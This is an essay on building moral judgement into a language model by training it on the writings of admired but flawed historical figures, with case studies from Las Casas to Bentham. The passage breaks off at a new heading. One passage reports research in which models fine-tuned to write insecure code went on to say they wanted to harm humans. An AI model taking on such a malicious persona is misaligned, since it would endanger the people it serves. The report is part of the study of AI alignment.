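# Combining the Strengths of Morally Flawed Exemplars in One Model

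## What the proposal is and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Some of that writing comes from people later generations admire for their moral judgement, though many of them were badly wrong about something. One proposal for giving a model good moral judgement is to train it on the writing of many such people at once, in the hope that it will keep what each got right and drop their errors.

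Two invented reformers in a slaveholding country in the 1840s illustrate the idea. One, an abolitionist, writes that slavery is a crime and must end at once, but also that women should not vote. The other, a suffragist, demands the vote for women but defends slaveholding. A developer trains one model on the collected works of both. If this works, the model condemns slavery for the abolitionist's reasons and supports votes for women for the suffragist's reasons, so its views are better than either writer's. But it could equally end up defending slavery and opposing votes for women, because the same works contain those views too.

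Each reformer is an *exemplar*, a person whom others admire for their moral character or judgement and use as a model. The abolitionist's case against slavery is an *insight*, a correct moral judgement, with its reasons, that most contemporaries lacked. The abolitionist's opposition to women's votes is a *failing*, a mistaken moral judgement or wrongful act by an otherwise admired person.

These labels presuppose that some past moral judgements were right and others wrong. The proposal assumes that slavery and denying women the vote were wrong, and that people who thought otherwise were mistaken. Philosophers dispute what makes such statements true, but the proposal doesn't depend on settling that dispute. It requires only some clear cases, and there is less basis for the labels where thoughtful people still disagree.

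### Admiration as a way of finding exemplars

*Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (Zagzebski, 2010) starts from good people, whereas many moral theories start from a concept, such as duty or happiness, and work out from it what a good person is. Linda Zagzebski borrows a theory of how words refer to things, which the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. People could talk about gold for millennia before anyone knew its atomic structure, because they could point to a lump of it and use "gold" to mean whatever was the same element as *that*. Zagzebski proposes that a good person is likewise a person like *that*, said while pointing to someone such as Confucius or Francis of Assisi. This leaves open the question of what makes these people good, which biographies and psychological studies can help to answer.

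In Zagzebski's theory, we identify exemplars through admiration. She treats it as an emotion that other people's reactions educate, and as generally trustworthy when it survives both reflection and criticism. She defines the rest of the moral vocabulary by reference to the people we identify this way. A virtue is a trait we admire in an admirable person, one that makes the person "paradigmatically good in a certain respect". A right act is one that the admirable person would take the balance of reasons to favour in the circumstances. A duty is an act that such a person would feel guilty for not doing.

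These definitions give different results for the abolitionist. The definition of virtue considers each respect separately, and Zagzebski adds that a person who is admirable in some respect is imitable in that respect, which is very nearly the proposal. The definition of a right act, however, depends on the whole person. The abolitionist would take the balance of reasons to favour voting against a bill to give women the vote, so the definition would make that vote right. Zagzebski could reply that the abolitionist is therefore not an exemplar, since she uses the word to mean a paradigmatically good person. But that would disqualify a great many historical figures, and her own choice of cases is less strict.

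One of those cases is Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector and former thief who risked his life to hide people from the Nazis in the sewers for months and bring them food. Birondo (2017), reviewing Zagzebski's book *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, lists his flaws. Socha helped at first only because the people in hiding paid him, he hoped to redeem his past sins, and when the survivors climbed out he announced to bystanders, "These are my Jews." Zagzebski still counts him as an exemplar. He is her example of a hero, whose dominant virtue is courage, alongside a saint who represents charity and a sage who represents wisdom. The book also changes whose judgment determines duty. A duty is now what people with *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, would judge to be the only option. That seems to leave room for learning courage from Socha while relying on someone wiser for questions of duty.

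Admiration can also pick out the wrong people. In 2010 Zagzebski allowed that a community might choose its exemplars so badly that even its concept of the good was mistaken. In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013), she argues more confidently that we could not be wrong about most exemplars, because "good" gets its reference from them, and a group that pointed to brutal and greedy people would mean something else by the word. This is little help to someone choosing training texts, who needs to avoid that group's heroes whatever the group means by "good". Her remark that outsiders often notice features that a community's exemplar lacks is more useful, since today's readers are outsiders to the 1840s. She also observes that some features of the people we recognize as exemplars changed after a moral revolution, such as the one in attitudes to race. Wilson and Watson, in their *Review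 Essay* on the book, count the fallibility of admiration among the important challenges to the theory, and Birondo worries that cross-cultural disagreements about who is admirable might come down to "some kind of cosmic Gallup poll".

### How a language model learns from text

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the first phase of building the model, software feeds it the opening of a document, and the model assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each word fragment) that might come next. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that did come next. It repeats this over a vast collection of books, articles, computer code and online conversations.

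Predicting text well can require arithmetic and an understanding of people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a document that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and starts to work out the answer. Continuing it correctly takes multiplication. In another example, a story has Linda ask David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and a plausible next sentence depends on what each of them believes and wants. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, a language model needs some internal model of Obama. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, the company behind the model Claude, call this kind of character a *persona*, meaning a coherent figure with an outlook and a manner that a language model can take on.

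*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Companies use it to turn a general predictor of text into an assistant, by training it on dialogues and reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. Marks and colleagues suggest that this selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from the repertoire the model learned in pre-training, rather than creating a new one. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains some otherwise odd results. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests went on to express a desire to harm humans. On this account, a person who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on the code shifts the model towards a malicious character.

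For the two reformers, this is both useful and risky. A model can learn an outlook from a person's writings and apply it to topics those writings never covered, which is what a developer wants from the abolitionist's reasons. But the abolitionist's writings on slavery are also evidence of what sort of person wrote them, and since that person opposed votes for women, the model may pick up that view too.

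### Why imitation seems to have a ceiling

Suppose that the model has read nothing except the two reformers, in equal amounts, and meets the question "Should women vote?" with no clue to who is about to answer. In its training texts half the answers are yes and half are no. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that really followed. If it gives "yes" a probability of *p*, and "no" the remainder, its average penalty is

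−½ log *p* − ½ log (1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* is exactly one half. A perfectly trained model that answers in proportion to its probabilities therefore supports women's votes half the time, and by the same reasoning it condemns slavery half the time. Each reformer was right on one question out of two, and so, on average, is the model. If the wording of the question does hint at the abolitionist, things get no better, because the best prediction is then the abolitionist's answer, failing included. (A present-day assistant would get both questions right, but it has also read what people wrote in the following 180 years.)

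Two essays from online discussions of AI safety make the general point. *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* argues that a huge model trained on human writing learns to predict people with IQs between 50 and 150, but not someone with an IQ of 1000, because no such person wrote any of the text. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* makes a similar argument about morals. It says that AI companies are now in effect copying moral experts at scale, and that this will stop working once systems go beyond human ability. Atticus Finch, the upright lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, never held superhuman power, so any account of what he would do with it is a guess. In the discussion below the essay, its author proposes training a model on the values of *Beowulf* to see whether it ever works out for itself that animal welfare matters.

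A commenter there replied that Finch's values and way of reasoning should be extended, rather than his particular acts. Han makes the same distinction in *Why do We Need to Employ Exemplars in Moral Education?*, where mere imitation means copying a behaviour on the spot, and emulation means working out the rules behind the behaviour and applying them in new situations. Experiments are needed to find out how far a language model emulates in this sense.

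The proposal requires much less than the *Beowulf* test, at least at first. Both right answers are already in the reformers' books, and the model only has to choose them. Mathematicians and computer scientists have shown that, under certain conditions, a model trained to imitate several experts can score higher than the best of them, which they call *transcendence*. The ceiling is a more serious problem when there is a *shared error*, a mistake that several exemplars make in the same direction, usually because it was the convention of their time. If both reformers had approved of child labour, choosing one's view over the other's would not help.

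### Exemplars for machines

The idea of teaching machines by moral example predates today's language models. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh translated part of Zagzebski's theory into formal logic in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (May 2018) and revised the translation in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018). Their scheme uses a utility function that assigns a number to every state of the world. An action is good if the states it brings about have more total utility than the states it ends. A learner admires another agent's action when it is pleased by the action and believes the action was good. After admiring an agent *n* times, the learner treats that agent as an exemplar and begins to study its traits. A trait pairs a kind of situation with a kind of action, and the learner generalizes it from repeated instances and then adopts it. In a small simulation,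 a seller truthfully reported that one item was new and another old. An observer that regarded the seller as an exemplar learned a form of honesty and described a further item truthfully.

The scheme tests whether the acts that trigger admiration are good, but it doesn't test the traits the learner then adopts. Enough speeches against slavery would make the abolitionist an exemplar. The learner would then notice that the abolitionist also speaks regularly against women's suffrage, and would adopt that trait too. The May 2018 version set a stricter standard for admiration, under which an admired act could have no bad effects at all, but it also tested only acts. Errors that exemplars share are a worse problem, because Govindarajulu and colleagues define a virtue as a trait that at least *n* virtuous agents possess. A prejudice common to enough admired people would therefore qualify as a virtue.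 An engineer could fix this by requiring each trait to score well on the utility function. But moral judgments would then depend mostly on that function and little on the exemplars, and the three researchers leave to future work the question of where the function should come from.

In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) recommended inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour, infers the goals that would best explain it, and gives those goals to a machine to pursue. They considered taking the behaviour from Plutarch's lives, the Bible and reports about Muhammad, with each culture choosing its own exemplars democratically, but judged such records too small and too remote from present situations. Instead they suggested building a modern "Plutarch" by asking many ordinary people to act in a set of benchmark situations. They conceded that the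 records would be only as good as the people, though they expected participants to behave better than usual because they would know they were being recorded. The method has no step for removing failings. Applied to the abolitionist, it would recover the abolitionist's goals, including keeping women from the polls.

Later proposals, aimed at language models, tend not to use real exemplars. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* holds that humans are ultimately too selfish to serve as exemplars for a very powerful system. Its author would have developers write an entire artificial training set in which humans behave as they really do, while every AI character acts for the good of all humanity and comments on the humans' misconduct. The author would keep the misconduct in because a model trained without it would not understand the people it was meant to serve. Anthropic's *The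 persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, suggests adding positive "AI role models" to training data, since the best-known fictional AIs include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. It describes the company's constitution for Claude, a document setting out the character Claude should have, as a step in that direction. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) quotes that constitution's aim of "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" and reports experiments with models fine-tuned on its own virtue-based constitution.

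An exemplar of this kind has only the failings its writers give it, but the writers are also people of their time. If the abolitionist had written an ideal character in the 1840s, that character would presumably have opposed votes for women and seen nothing wrong with doing so. None of these schemes involves recording where real people were right and wrong, then training a model to follow them only where they were right.

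### Picking the source and separating the strength

The success of such training depends partly on whether the model can learn whom to follow on which issue when the abolitionist and the suffragist disagree. Their books aren't labeled to show that the abolitionist is reliable only on slavery. The model might learn this from the developer's choice of texts, from patterns of agreement among many authors, or from the quality of the arguments. Mathematics and experiments can answer much of this question, because it concerns information and training methods.

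The other difficulty would remain even for a learner that always picked the right source. The abolitionist's insight about equality may not be separable from their error about women. Perhaps the abolitionist understood equality well and had never thought hard about women. Or perhaps someone who could not see women's claim to equality only partly understood equality, in which case a model that learns their reasons learns something defective. Philosophers who accept the *unity of the virtues*, the thesis that nobody fully has one moral virtue without having the others, lean towards the second view. If they are right, a model could give the correct verdict on both slavery and votes for women and still go wrong on the next issue, where it has no verdict to copy and must rely on the reasons.

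## Recording what each figure saw and what each missed

A developer who wants a model to follow the abolitionist on slavery and the suffragist on the vote needs a record of where each was right. The natural form for this record is a table with a row for each figure and a column for each issue. Each cell gives the figure's judgement, the text or act that reveals it, the date, and whether the figure was right, wrong or silent on the issue.

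A developer also needs the table to record whether each figure expressed a failing in writing or only acted on it. A language model learns about a written failing from the figure's own words, but if a slaveholder never defended slavery in print, it learns about that failing mostly from other people's accounts. The table should also record whether other exemplars shared the error and whether the figure later corrected it.

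Filling in the cells requires both primary texts, because admirers quote selectively, and historians' accounts, because nobody's writings reveal everything. In *The use of biographical narratives in exemplarist moral education*, Brooks, Coates and Gulliford (2021) recommend reading several biographies of the same person and considering each biographer's aims. Biographers often choose subjects they admire, and their admiration affects what they include.

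### Las Casas

Bartolomé de las Casas was a Spanish colonist in the Caribbean who became a priest and spent decades defending the Indigenous peoples of the Americas. In 1516 he sent the Crown a plan to save the Taíno, the people of the Antilles, whom the colonists were working to death. *From Slave Driver to Abolitionist* (Mendez Alonzo, 2015) quotes his request that the king keep twenty black or other slaves in the mines of each community, in place of Indians, and his promise that this would produce more gold. Las Casas kept making such requests for a quarter of a century. In 1531 he asked for five or six hundred black slaves for each island. In 1542 he proposed a ban on making Indians carry loads, and wanted black slaves to repair the roads so that carts and pack animals could be used instead.

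His 1542 petition proposed using African slaves out of concern for Indigenous Americans, so his remedy for one wrong was to commit another. A table puts the two groups in separate columns, but the petition deals with both in one paragraph. A developer can't keep his concern for Indigenous Americans as an insight and treat his proposal to use African slaves as an unrelated lapse.

Las Casas later told the story in a chapter of his *History of the Indies* translated as *How the slave trade from Africa to the Americas began*. Some colonists had promised to free their Indians if he got them permission to import a dozen slaves. The royal council licensed 4,000. By the time he wrote the chapter, he believed that colonists had brought more than 100,000 Africans to the Indies, and the Indians were still not free. He had concluded that enslaving Africans was as unjust as enslaving Indians, and he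 feared that neither his ignorance nor his good intentions would excuse him before God.

Las Casas changed his mind largely because of facts. The law he accepted allowed the enslavement of prisoners taken in a just war, and Mendez Alonzo argues that he assumed the Africans on sale were such prisoners or were already slaves. The Taíno had attacked nobody, and Portuguese chronicles of the raids in West Africa described no just war there either, so his argument for the Indians applied equally to the Africans. (Some scholars think that meeting enslaved people and seeing their suffering changed his mind before the chronicles did.) This is one of the more encouraging entries in the table, because the reasons behind his insight were good enough to correct his failing. However, he corrected it only after 1542, a quarter of a century after his first petition.

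Others shared Las Casas's error. In 1517 a group of Hieronymite friars in the Caribbean also recommended importing slaves, and slavery had existed in the colonies since 1501. A few clergy did recognize the error. Orique's *A Comparison of the Voices of the Spanish Bartolomé de Las Casas* compares him with Fernando Oliveira, a Portuguese priest who in 1555 publicly condemned, in print, the wars that supplied the African slave trade.

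The entry on Las Casas needs dates because his petitions had effects within a few years, but his repentance was not published until 1875. His criticisms of African slavery are also only a small fraction of his writings, so someone who read a random sample would probably miss that he changed his mind.

### Jefferson and Mill

Thomas Jefferson, the main author of the American Declaration of Independence, needs two entries for failings, one of them for a view he put in writing. His *Notes on the State of Virginia*, written in the early 1780s, calls slavery "the most unremitting despotism" on the master's side and describes a plan to free everyone born to enslaved parents after a certain date. The plan also required those people to leave the country. In defending that requirement, a few pages from his insight about slavery, he put forward "as a suspicion only" that black people were inferior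 to whites in body and mind, though he thought their moral sense equal and blamed thefts by slaves on their situation.

Jefferson's other failing was his conduct. He enslaved more than six hundred people over his life, according to *Thomas Jefferson's Attitudes Toward Slavery*, from Monticello, the museum at his former plantation. In the *Notes* he worried that the children of slaveholders watch a parent rage at a slave and then copy it, "for man is an imitative animal". A model that reads only his arguments against slavery would get little hint of his own conduct as a slaveholder, which children in such a household could see directly.

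Many Virginian planters shared both failings, but some of Jefferson's contemporaries did better. Monticello's *Jefferson and Slavery* contrasts him with George Washington, whose will freed the people he enslaved, and with the northern states, which by 1804 had all set dates for ending slavery. Jefferson freed seven people. He died owing more than $100,000, and the sale of the others to help pay his debts separated families.

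Benjamin Banneker, a free black astronomer and almanac author, criticized Jefferson in a 1791 letter, which the National Park Service reproduces. He reminded Jefferson of his words about natural liberty and told him he was guilty of what he "professedly detested in others". In his reply, *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Benjamin Banneker*, Jefferson politely wrote that nobody wished more than he did to see proof that black people had equal talents. But in 1809 he told the poet Joel Barlow that Banneker had a mind of very common stature. Jefferson supported the same plan of emancipation and removal until his death, so the table should record no correction.

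The English philosopher John Stuart Mill's insight and failing appear even closer together, in consecutive paragraphs of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. In the next paragraph, he excludes children and "backward states of society", and adds that despotism is a legitimate way to govern barbarians if it improves them. He also acted on this view during the thirty-five years he spent drafting dispatches on India for the East India Company, as UCLA's *Organic Conservatism, Administrative Realism, and the Imperialist Ethos* recounts. Yet he also wrote *The Subjection of Women* (1869), one of the great arguments for equality between the sexes. According to an editorial note to the combined edition, *On Liberty and The Subjection of Women*, he held it back for years because he feared his peers would condemn him for applying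 his principle of liberty to women.

Mill's view of empire was conventional among leading liberals of his time. But Pitts shows in *A Turn to Empire* that Adam Smith, Edmund Burke and Jeremy Bentham had criticized European empires as unjust two generations earlier. Liberals then became more confident in their own civilization and less tolerant of others, so a developer can't assume that later figures are safer to learn from than earlier ones.

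Historians also disagree about how bad this failing was. Tunick's *Tolerant Imperialism* draws on Mill's wider writings and his work for the company to argue that Mill wanted legal rights and toleration for Indians, and didn't think uncivilized peoples forfeited the principle of liberty. This is hard to reconcile with the passage in *On Liberty*, though it may well describe how Mill behaved in office. Even on Tunick's reading, Mill defended British rule over India, so the mark stays at "wrong", with a note of the dispute.

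### Stanton and Gandhi

Elizabeth Cady Stanton opposed slavery and helped organize the 1848 convention at Seneca Falls, New York, that demanded votes for American women. After the Civil War, Congress proposed the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred states from denying the vote because of race but not because of sex. Stanton opposed it. In speeches and articles in 1869, she used ethnic slurs for black and immigrant men and protested that these men, whom she considered ignorant, would make laws for educated women.

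Some white suffragists agreed with Stanton. Others, including Lucy Stone, supported the Fifteenth Amendment and formed a rival organization. Frederick Douglass, the black abolitionist who had backed Stanton at Seneca Falls, objected in person. Stanton didn't correct herself. In the 1890s she argued that only people who could read and write English should vote, and her daughter Harriot Stanton Blatch opposed her in print.

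Mohandas Gandhi worked as a lawyer in South Africa from 1893 to 1914, and developed his methods of nonviolent resistance there while campaigning for the rights of Indian settlers. In an 1896 speech in Bombay, he complained that Europeans wanted to degrade Indians to the level of Africans, whom he referred to with a slur and called lazy and naked. Many Indian and European settlers held the same view. In 1908 he told an audience in Johannesburg that he hoped all the races there would mix and produce a new civilization. Ramachandra Guha, in *Gandhi Before India* (2013), describes a man who outgrew his early prejudice. Ashwin Desai and Goolam Vahed are less forgiving in *The South African Gandhi* (2015), and emphasize how far he kept the Indian struggle apart from the African one. It seems fair to record his prejudice as partly corrected.

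Gandhi's views on caste need their own entry. He campaigned for decades against untouchability, the treatment of the lowest groups in Hindu society as polluting, but for much of that time he defended the hereditary division of Hindus into four orders. B. R. Ambedkar, a jurist born into an untouchable caste, attacked this defence in *Annihilation of Caste* (1936). Gandhi moved much closer to Ambedkar's position in his last years, when he encouraged marriage between castes.

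### Lay and Bentham

Some people were ahead of their time on several issues at once. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who settled in Pennsylvania in the 1730s, published an attack on slave-keeping in 1737, when many leading Quakers owned slaves. According to Marcus Rediker's biography, *The Fearless Benjamin Lay* (2017), he also refused to eat meat, made his own clothes to avoid anything produced by slaves, opposed the death penalty and treated women as equals. In one story, Lay kept a neighbour's child at his house all day without telling the parents, so that they would feel what they inflicted on the parents of a girl they enslaved. It is debatable whether that counts as a failing.

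Lay's row lists almost no mistakes, but he left only one book. People who wrote little will tend to look better in a table like this because they left less evidence of their mistakes, so a developer should distinguish the questions a figure never addressed from those the figure got right.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, argued in a 1789 book that what matters in our treatment of animals is whether they can suffer, and he compared their position with that of slaves. He called on France to give up its colonies, and around 1785 he wrote a long argument against punishing sex between men. He never published that argument, and it didn't appear until 1978. So a figure can have an insight that is missing from his published work, as Mill's was for years before his book on women came out.

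In the 1790s Bentham designed a national company to run hundreds of large workhouses, with the power to seize beggars and to profit from the labour of the children it raised. This failing was in his writings, and it was mostly his own rather than his era's, since the scheme was never adopted even at a time when the poor were treated harshly.

| Figure | Saw | Missed | How it shows | Own or shared | Later corrected |
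|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Casas | Injustice of enslaving Indigenous Americans | Asked for enslaved Africans to replace them | Written and acted on | Shared with other clergy | Yes, after 1542 |
| Jefferson | Slavery as despotism | Suspected black people were inferior | Written | Shared | No |
| Jefferson | Slavery as despotism | Enslaved over 600 people | Lived | Shared with other planters | No |
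| Mill | Equality of women | Defended despotism over "barbarians" | Written and lived | Shared with liberals of his generation | No |
| Stanton | Votes for women | Contempt for black and immigrant voters | Written | Shared with some suffragists | No |
| Gandhi | Nonviolent resistance, rights of Indians | Contempt for Africans | Written | Shared with many settlers | Partly, from about 1908 |
| Gandhi | Wrong of untouchability | Defended hereditary orders | Written | Shared | Mostly, late in life |
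| Lay | Slavery, animals, death penalty | Nothing clear | Silent on much | – | – |
| Bentham | Animals, colonies, sex between men | Forced labour for the poor | Written | Mostly his own | No |

Each row profiles one person, and comparing the rows shows which errors they shared. Jefferson, Mill, Stanton and Gandhi lived across four continents and about two centuries, and they fought wrongs ranging from slavery to untouchability, yet all four ranked peoples or races and put their own above others. The others could have corrected an error that only one of them made, but they would have confirmed one another in this one, which affects how a developer should choose and weight their texts.

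### Whether insight and blindness usually go together

These seven people were chosen because they are instructive, so they can't show how common the pattern is. A slaveholder who wrote that all men are created equal makes a more memorable story than a reformer whose other opinions were ordinary. For an unbiased count, researchers would need to choose the figures and issues before looking up what each figure believed.

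Even then, it might mean little that a figure was right on some issues and wrong on others. Suppose a figure has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each of ten issues, independently. The chance of being right on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so roughly two thirds of such admirable people would be wrong on at least one. A better question is whether being right about one group makes someone more likely to be right about another.

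Mill complained in *On Liberty* that reformers ahead of their society had tried to change its feelings on the points where they themselves dissented, rather than defend dissenters in general. He noted that the first Protestants were mostly as intolerant as the church they left.

Psychologists have studied whether people who are hostile to one group are also hostile to others, a tendency they call generalized prejudice. In *Problems in Prejudice* (1946), Eugene Hartley asked American college students how close a relationship they would accept with members of dozens of groups, three of which he had invented. Students who rejected the real groups also tended to reject the invented ones, with a correlation of about 0.8. Some of that correlation probably comes from people using the same part of an answer scale whatever the question.

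*Is Group Membership Necessary for Understanding Generalized Prejudice?* (Bergh et al., 2016) reports seven studies of what the general tendency consists of, including national samples of 9,907 and 4,037 people. Women who scored high on generalized prejudice devalued women too, and personality predicted prejudice against low-status groups far better than prejudice against high-status ones. The common element therefore seems to be looking down on marginalized people rather than disliking outsiders. On that account, Stanton is unusual because she defended one low-status group while disparaging others.

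The Moral Expansiveness Scale measures concern directly. Crimston and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Expansiveness*, gave people thirty entities, from relatives and foreigners to murderers, chimpanzees and trees, and asked them to place each in one of four zones of moral concern. An entity scores from 0, outside the boundary, to 3, in the innermost circle, which makes the maximum 90. Over six studies the total was reliable and predicted how willing people were to make sacrifices for others, including people outside their own group and animals. But a long scale can be reliable even when its items are only loosely connected. Thirty items with an average correlation of 0.2 have a reliability, by the usual formula, of

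(30 × 0.2) / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 0.88.

A person with a high total can therefore still leave particular groups outside.

In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) built a scale for speciesism, the belief that members of some species matter less because of their species, and tested it in five studies with online and student samples. People who scored higher on speciesism also tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia, though the correlations were far from perfect.

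A correlation of that sort still allows for many people like Jefferson or Stanton. If the correlation is 0.3 and concern for each of two groups follows a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above average in concern for one group (roughly the top 2 per cent) would on average be only 0.6 standard deviations above average for the other. About one in four such people would have below-average concern for the other group. With a correlation of 0.5, about one in eight would.

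So concern for one group seems to extend to others, though too weakly to rely on in any single case. The evidence is also indirect, because these surveys ask living people about issues on which public opinion has largely formed, whereas Las Casas and Lay reached their views when almost nobody around them agreed. Political camps now bundle many of the surveyed issues together, which could raise the correlations.

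### Whose standard, and how much of the person

Each "wrong" in the table is judged against a standard. The least disputable standard is the figure's own, which Banneker used against Jefferson. But it doesn't cover failings that the figure's principles allow, as Mill's allowed colonial despotism. Critics from the same period provide a second check. Douglass and Ambedkar saw what Stanton and Gandhi missed, so these marks don't depend on hindsight.

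Judging figures by present-day standards catches errors that a whole period shared, but it also introduces the errors of the present. Whether a developer marks eating meat as a failing in most rows or in none depends on whether they think it is seriously wrong, so cells like these are best left unmarked. It also helps to record which standards condemn each failing, because a mark supported by all three is much more secure than one based only on the developer's opinion.

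The choice of rows can also be biased. Engelen and Archer (2025), in *Imitating or Emulating?*, describe a course at Tilburg University in which about a thousand students named people they morally admired. Ninety per cent of the men chose a man, while 55 per cent of the women chose a woman. A table one team compiled from its own heroes would probably be similarly lopsided.

Another question is whether to admire the whole person or only single ideals in them. Jean Vanier, Zagzebski's main example of a moral saint, shows the danger of admiring the whole person. He founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. Shortly after his death in 2019, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche upheld accusations by six women that he had used his spiritual authority to sexually abuse them. Brooks and colleagues point out that Zagzebski had claimed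 to be more certain that Vanier was admirable than of how to define compassion. They write that the admiration vanishes once the facts are known, and that even the sincerity of his care comes into question.

Vanier's failings don't show that everything he stood for was mistaken. The case for living alongside people with intellectual disabilities rests on what such a life is like for them, which others can check. Anything that depended on Vanier's word or character loses its support. This suggests that when an author's failings come to light late, the arguments that hold up without the author should be kept and the author's testimony should be dropped.

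Carpenter, in *On the Use and Misuse of Moral Exemplars for Self-Improvement*, defends this kind of partial admiration. On the Platonic and Buddhist view she describes, an exemplar is useful for helping us see what they were attending to. Her example of someone who missed this is Aristodemus, who followed Socrates everywhere and copied his habit of going barefoot, but learned almost nothing from him despite learning a good deal about him. On this view, an exemplar needn't be a saint, because even a mediocre person can get one important thing right.

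Engelen and Archer reach a similar conclusion by separating an exemplar's values from their behaviour. Someone who admires the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg might copy her school strikes, or promote the same value by becoming a climate scientist. They think people with one outstanding trait often make better models than saints, whose perfection can discourage people. Their evidence is weaker than their argument, though, because the course produced no systematic improvement on their psychological measures.

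A table that compares historical figures issue by issue requires a model to admire individual ideals rather than whole people, because it can't follow both Jefferson and Banneker in everything.

### Whether the table makes the figures unnecessary

A developer who can already mark every failing doesn't seem to need the figures. Carpenter traces this objection to Plato's *Meno*, in which Anytus, a respectable Athenian, claims that any gentleman of the city can teach virtue by example. She asks on Plato's behalf how we will know whom to emulate if we don't know what is good, and why we should emulate anyone if we do. Zagzebski answers that we identify exemplars by admiring them. Carpenter replies that Plato knew how widely people had admired Alcibiades, who later betrayed Athens.

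The objection holds for settled issues. Nobody needs Las Casas to learn that slavery is wrong, and a model that only reproduced the table's verdicts would add nothing that present-day assistants lack.

But recognizing a good argument is easier than finding one. Most people would need some time to find the two prime factors of 8,051, yet anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, very few people in the 1780s could have produced Bentham's argument about animals, though a great many can follow it now. Moral arguments are harder to check than multiplication, however. Jefferson read Banneker's letter and continued to enslave people. Today's developers recognize the letter's force partly because readers have argued about it for two centuries, and developers won't have that help with a new argument on an open issue.

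The figures' writings also contain far more than verdicts. Marking seven people right or wrong on ten issues gives seventy yes-or-no answers, while their collected works run to millions of words. Las Casas, for example, explains how Spanish demand led the Portuguese to seize more people and led Africans to wage wars to sell captives, so that the buyers shared the blame for all of it. A developer can mark slavery as wrong without knowing this reasoning, which also applies to goods that people buy today.

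Finally, a figure's record on settled issues can show how much to trust them on open ones. Suppose that half of all moral writers are perceptive and right on 80 per cent of hard issues, while the others are right on 50 per cent. A writer picked at random has a 65 per cent chance of being right on a new issue. If that writer was right on all four settled issues examined, the odds that they are perceptive rise from even to (0.8/0.5)⁴, or about 6.6 to 1, and the chance that they are right on the next issue rises to 76 per cent.

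That gain depends on figures who were perceptive about one issue also being perceptive about others, and the surveys suggest only a weak link. A developer could test this by hiding some settled issues and checking whether each figure's record on the rest predicts their record on the hidden ones. The calculation also treats each figure separately, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that the most trusted figures all made.

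## Deciding whether a moral strength can be separated from its owner's failings

The weak correlations in the surveys don't refute the unity of the virtues. If the virtues require one another, many people whom a survey would rate as just, including the abolitionist, have only part of justice.

### From Plato to Aquinas

In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates asks the teacher Protagoras whether the parts of virtue, such as justice, temperance and holiness, are like the parts of a face, which look different and do different jobs, or like pieces of gold, which differ only in size. Protagoras chooses the face, and says that many people are brave but unjust. Socrates later replies that boldness without knowledge is a kind of madness, and that courage is knowing what to fear and what not to. If every virtue is knowledge of good and bad, as courage is here, then all the virtues are the same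 thing.

Most later defenders of unity have settled for a weaker thesis, that the virtues differ but nobody fully has one without the others. Bailey (2010), in *What Knowledge is Necessary for Virtue?*, calls this reciprocity, to keep it apart from Socrates' view. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, argued for it in two steps. Some people are brave or fair-minded from birth, which he calls natural virtue. Natural virtue can do harm without practical wisdom, just as a strong man who can't see will fall heavily, so virtue in the strict sense requires practical wisdom. But practical wisdom also requires good ends, and a person's character affects which ends look good. Nobody therefore has practical wisdom without the moral virtues. Together the steps give

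one virtue → practical wisdom → every virtue.

Aristotle conceded that a person can have some natural virtues without others. His argument that the strict virtues come together depends on practical wisdom being a single thing. If people had one kind of practical wisdom for danger and another for money, courage would require only the first kind, and a courageous person could still lack generosity.

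Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, developed both steps in the *Disputed Question on the Cardinal Virtues*. His cardinal virtues are prudence (practical wisdom), justice, fortitude and temperance. He holds that an imperfect virtue, such as a merciful temperament, makes someone good only in a certain respect. A person can have one imperfect virtue without the others, and Aquinas compares someone who acts on one without prudence to a running horse that cannot see. A perfect virtue makes a person and their acts good without qualification, and anyone who has one perfect virtue has them all. He adds that vice spoils prudence as illness spoils the sense of taste, because bad ends look desirable to a vicious person.

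Aquinas's highest grade of virtue also requires charity, the love of God, which God gives directly. *Aquinas, Scotus, and the Fragmentation of Virtuous Character* points out that this leaves his theory less unified than it looks, because a new convert could receive all the God-given virtues and still have none of the naturally acquired ones.

Aquinas also considers the objection that a person might have prudence about just acts but not about brave ones, just as a craftsman can know how to make tools and nothing else. He answers that different crafts rest on unrelated principles, while moral principles depend on one another, like those of geometry, where a mistake about one leads to mistakes throughout. For example, someone with a weak grasp of the principle that we shouldn't simply follow our lusts will sometimes wrong another person in pursuing them.

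The geometry comparison supports less than Aquinas wanted. Euclid proved his first 28 propositions without using his postulate about parallel lines, so a student who misunderstood that postulate could still prove all 28 correctly. An error spreads only to the conclusions that depend on it. Likewise, the abolitionist's view of women damages the case against slavery only if that case relies on it.

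### Right judgement without right choice

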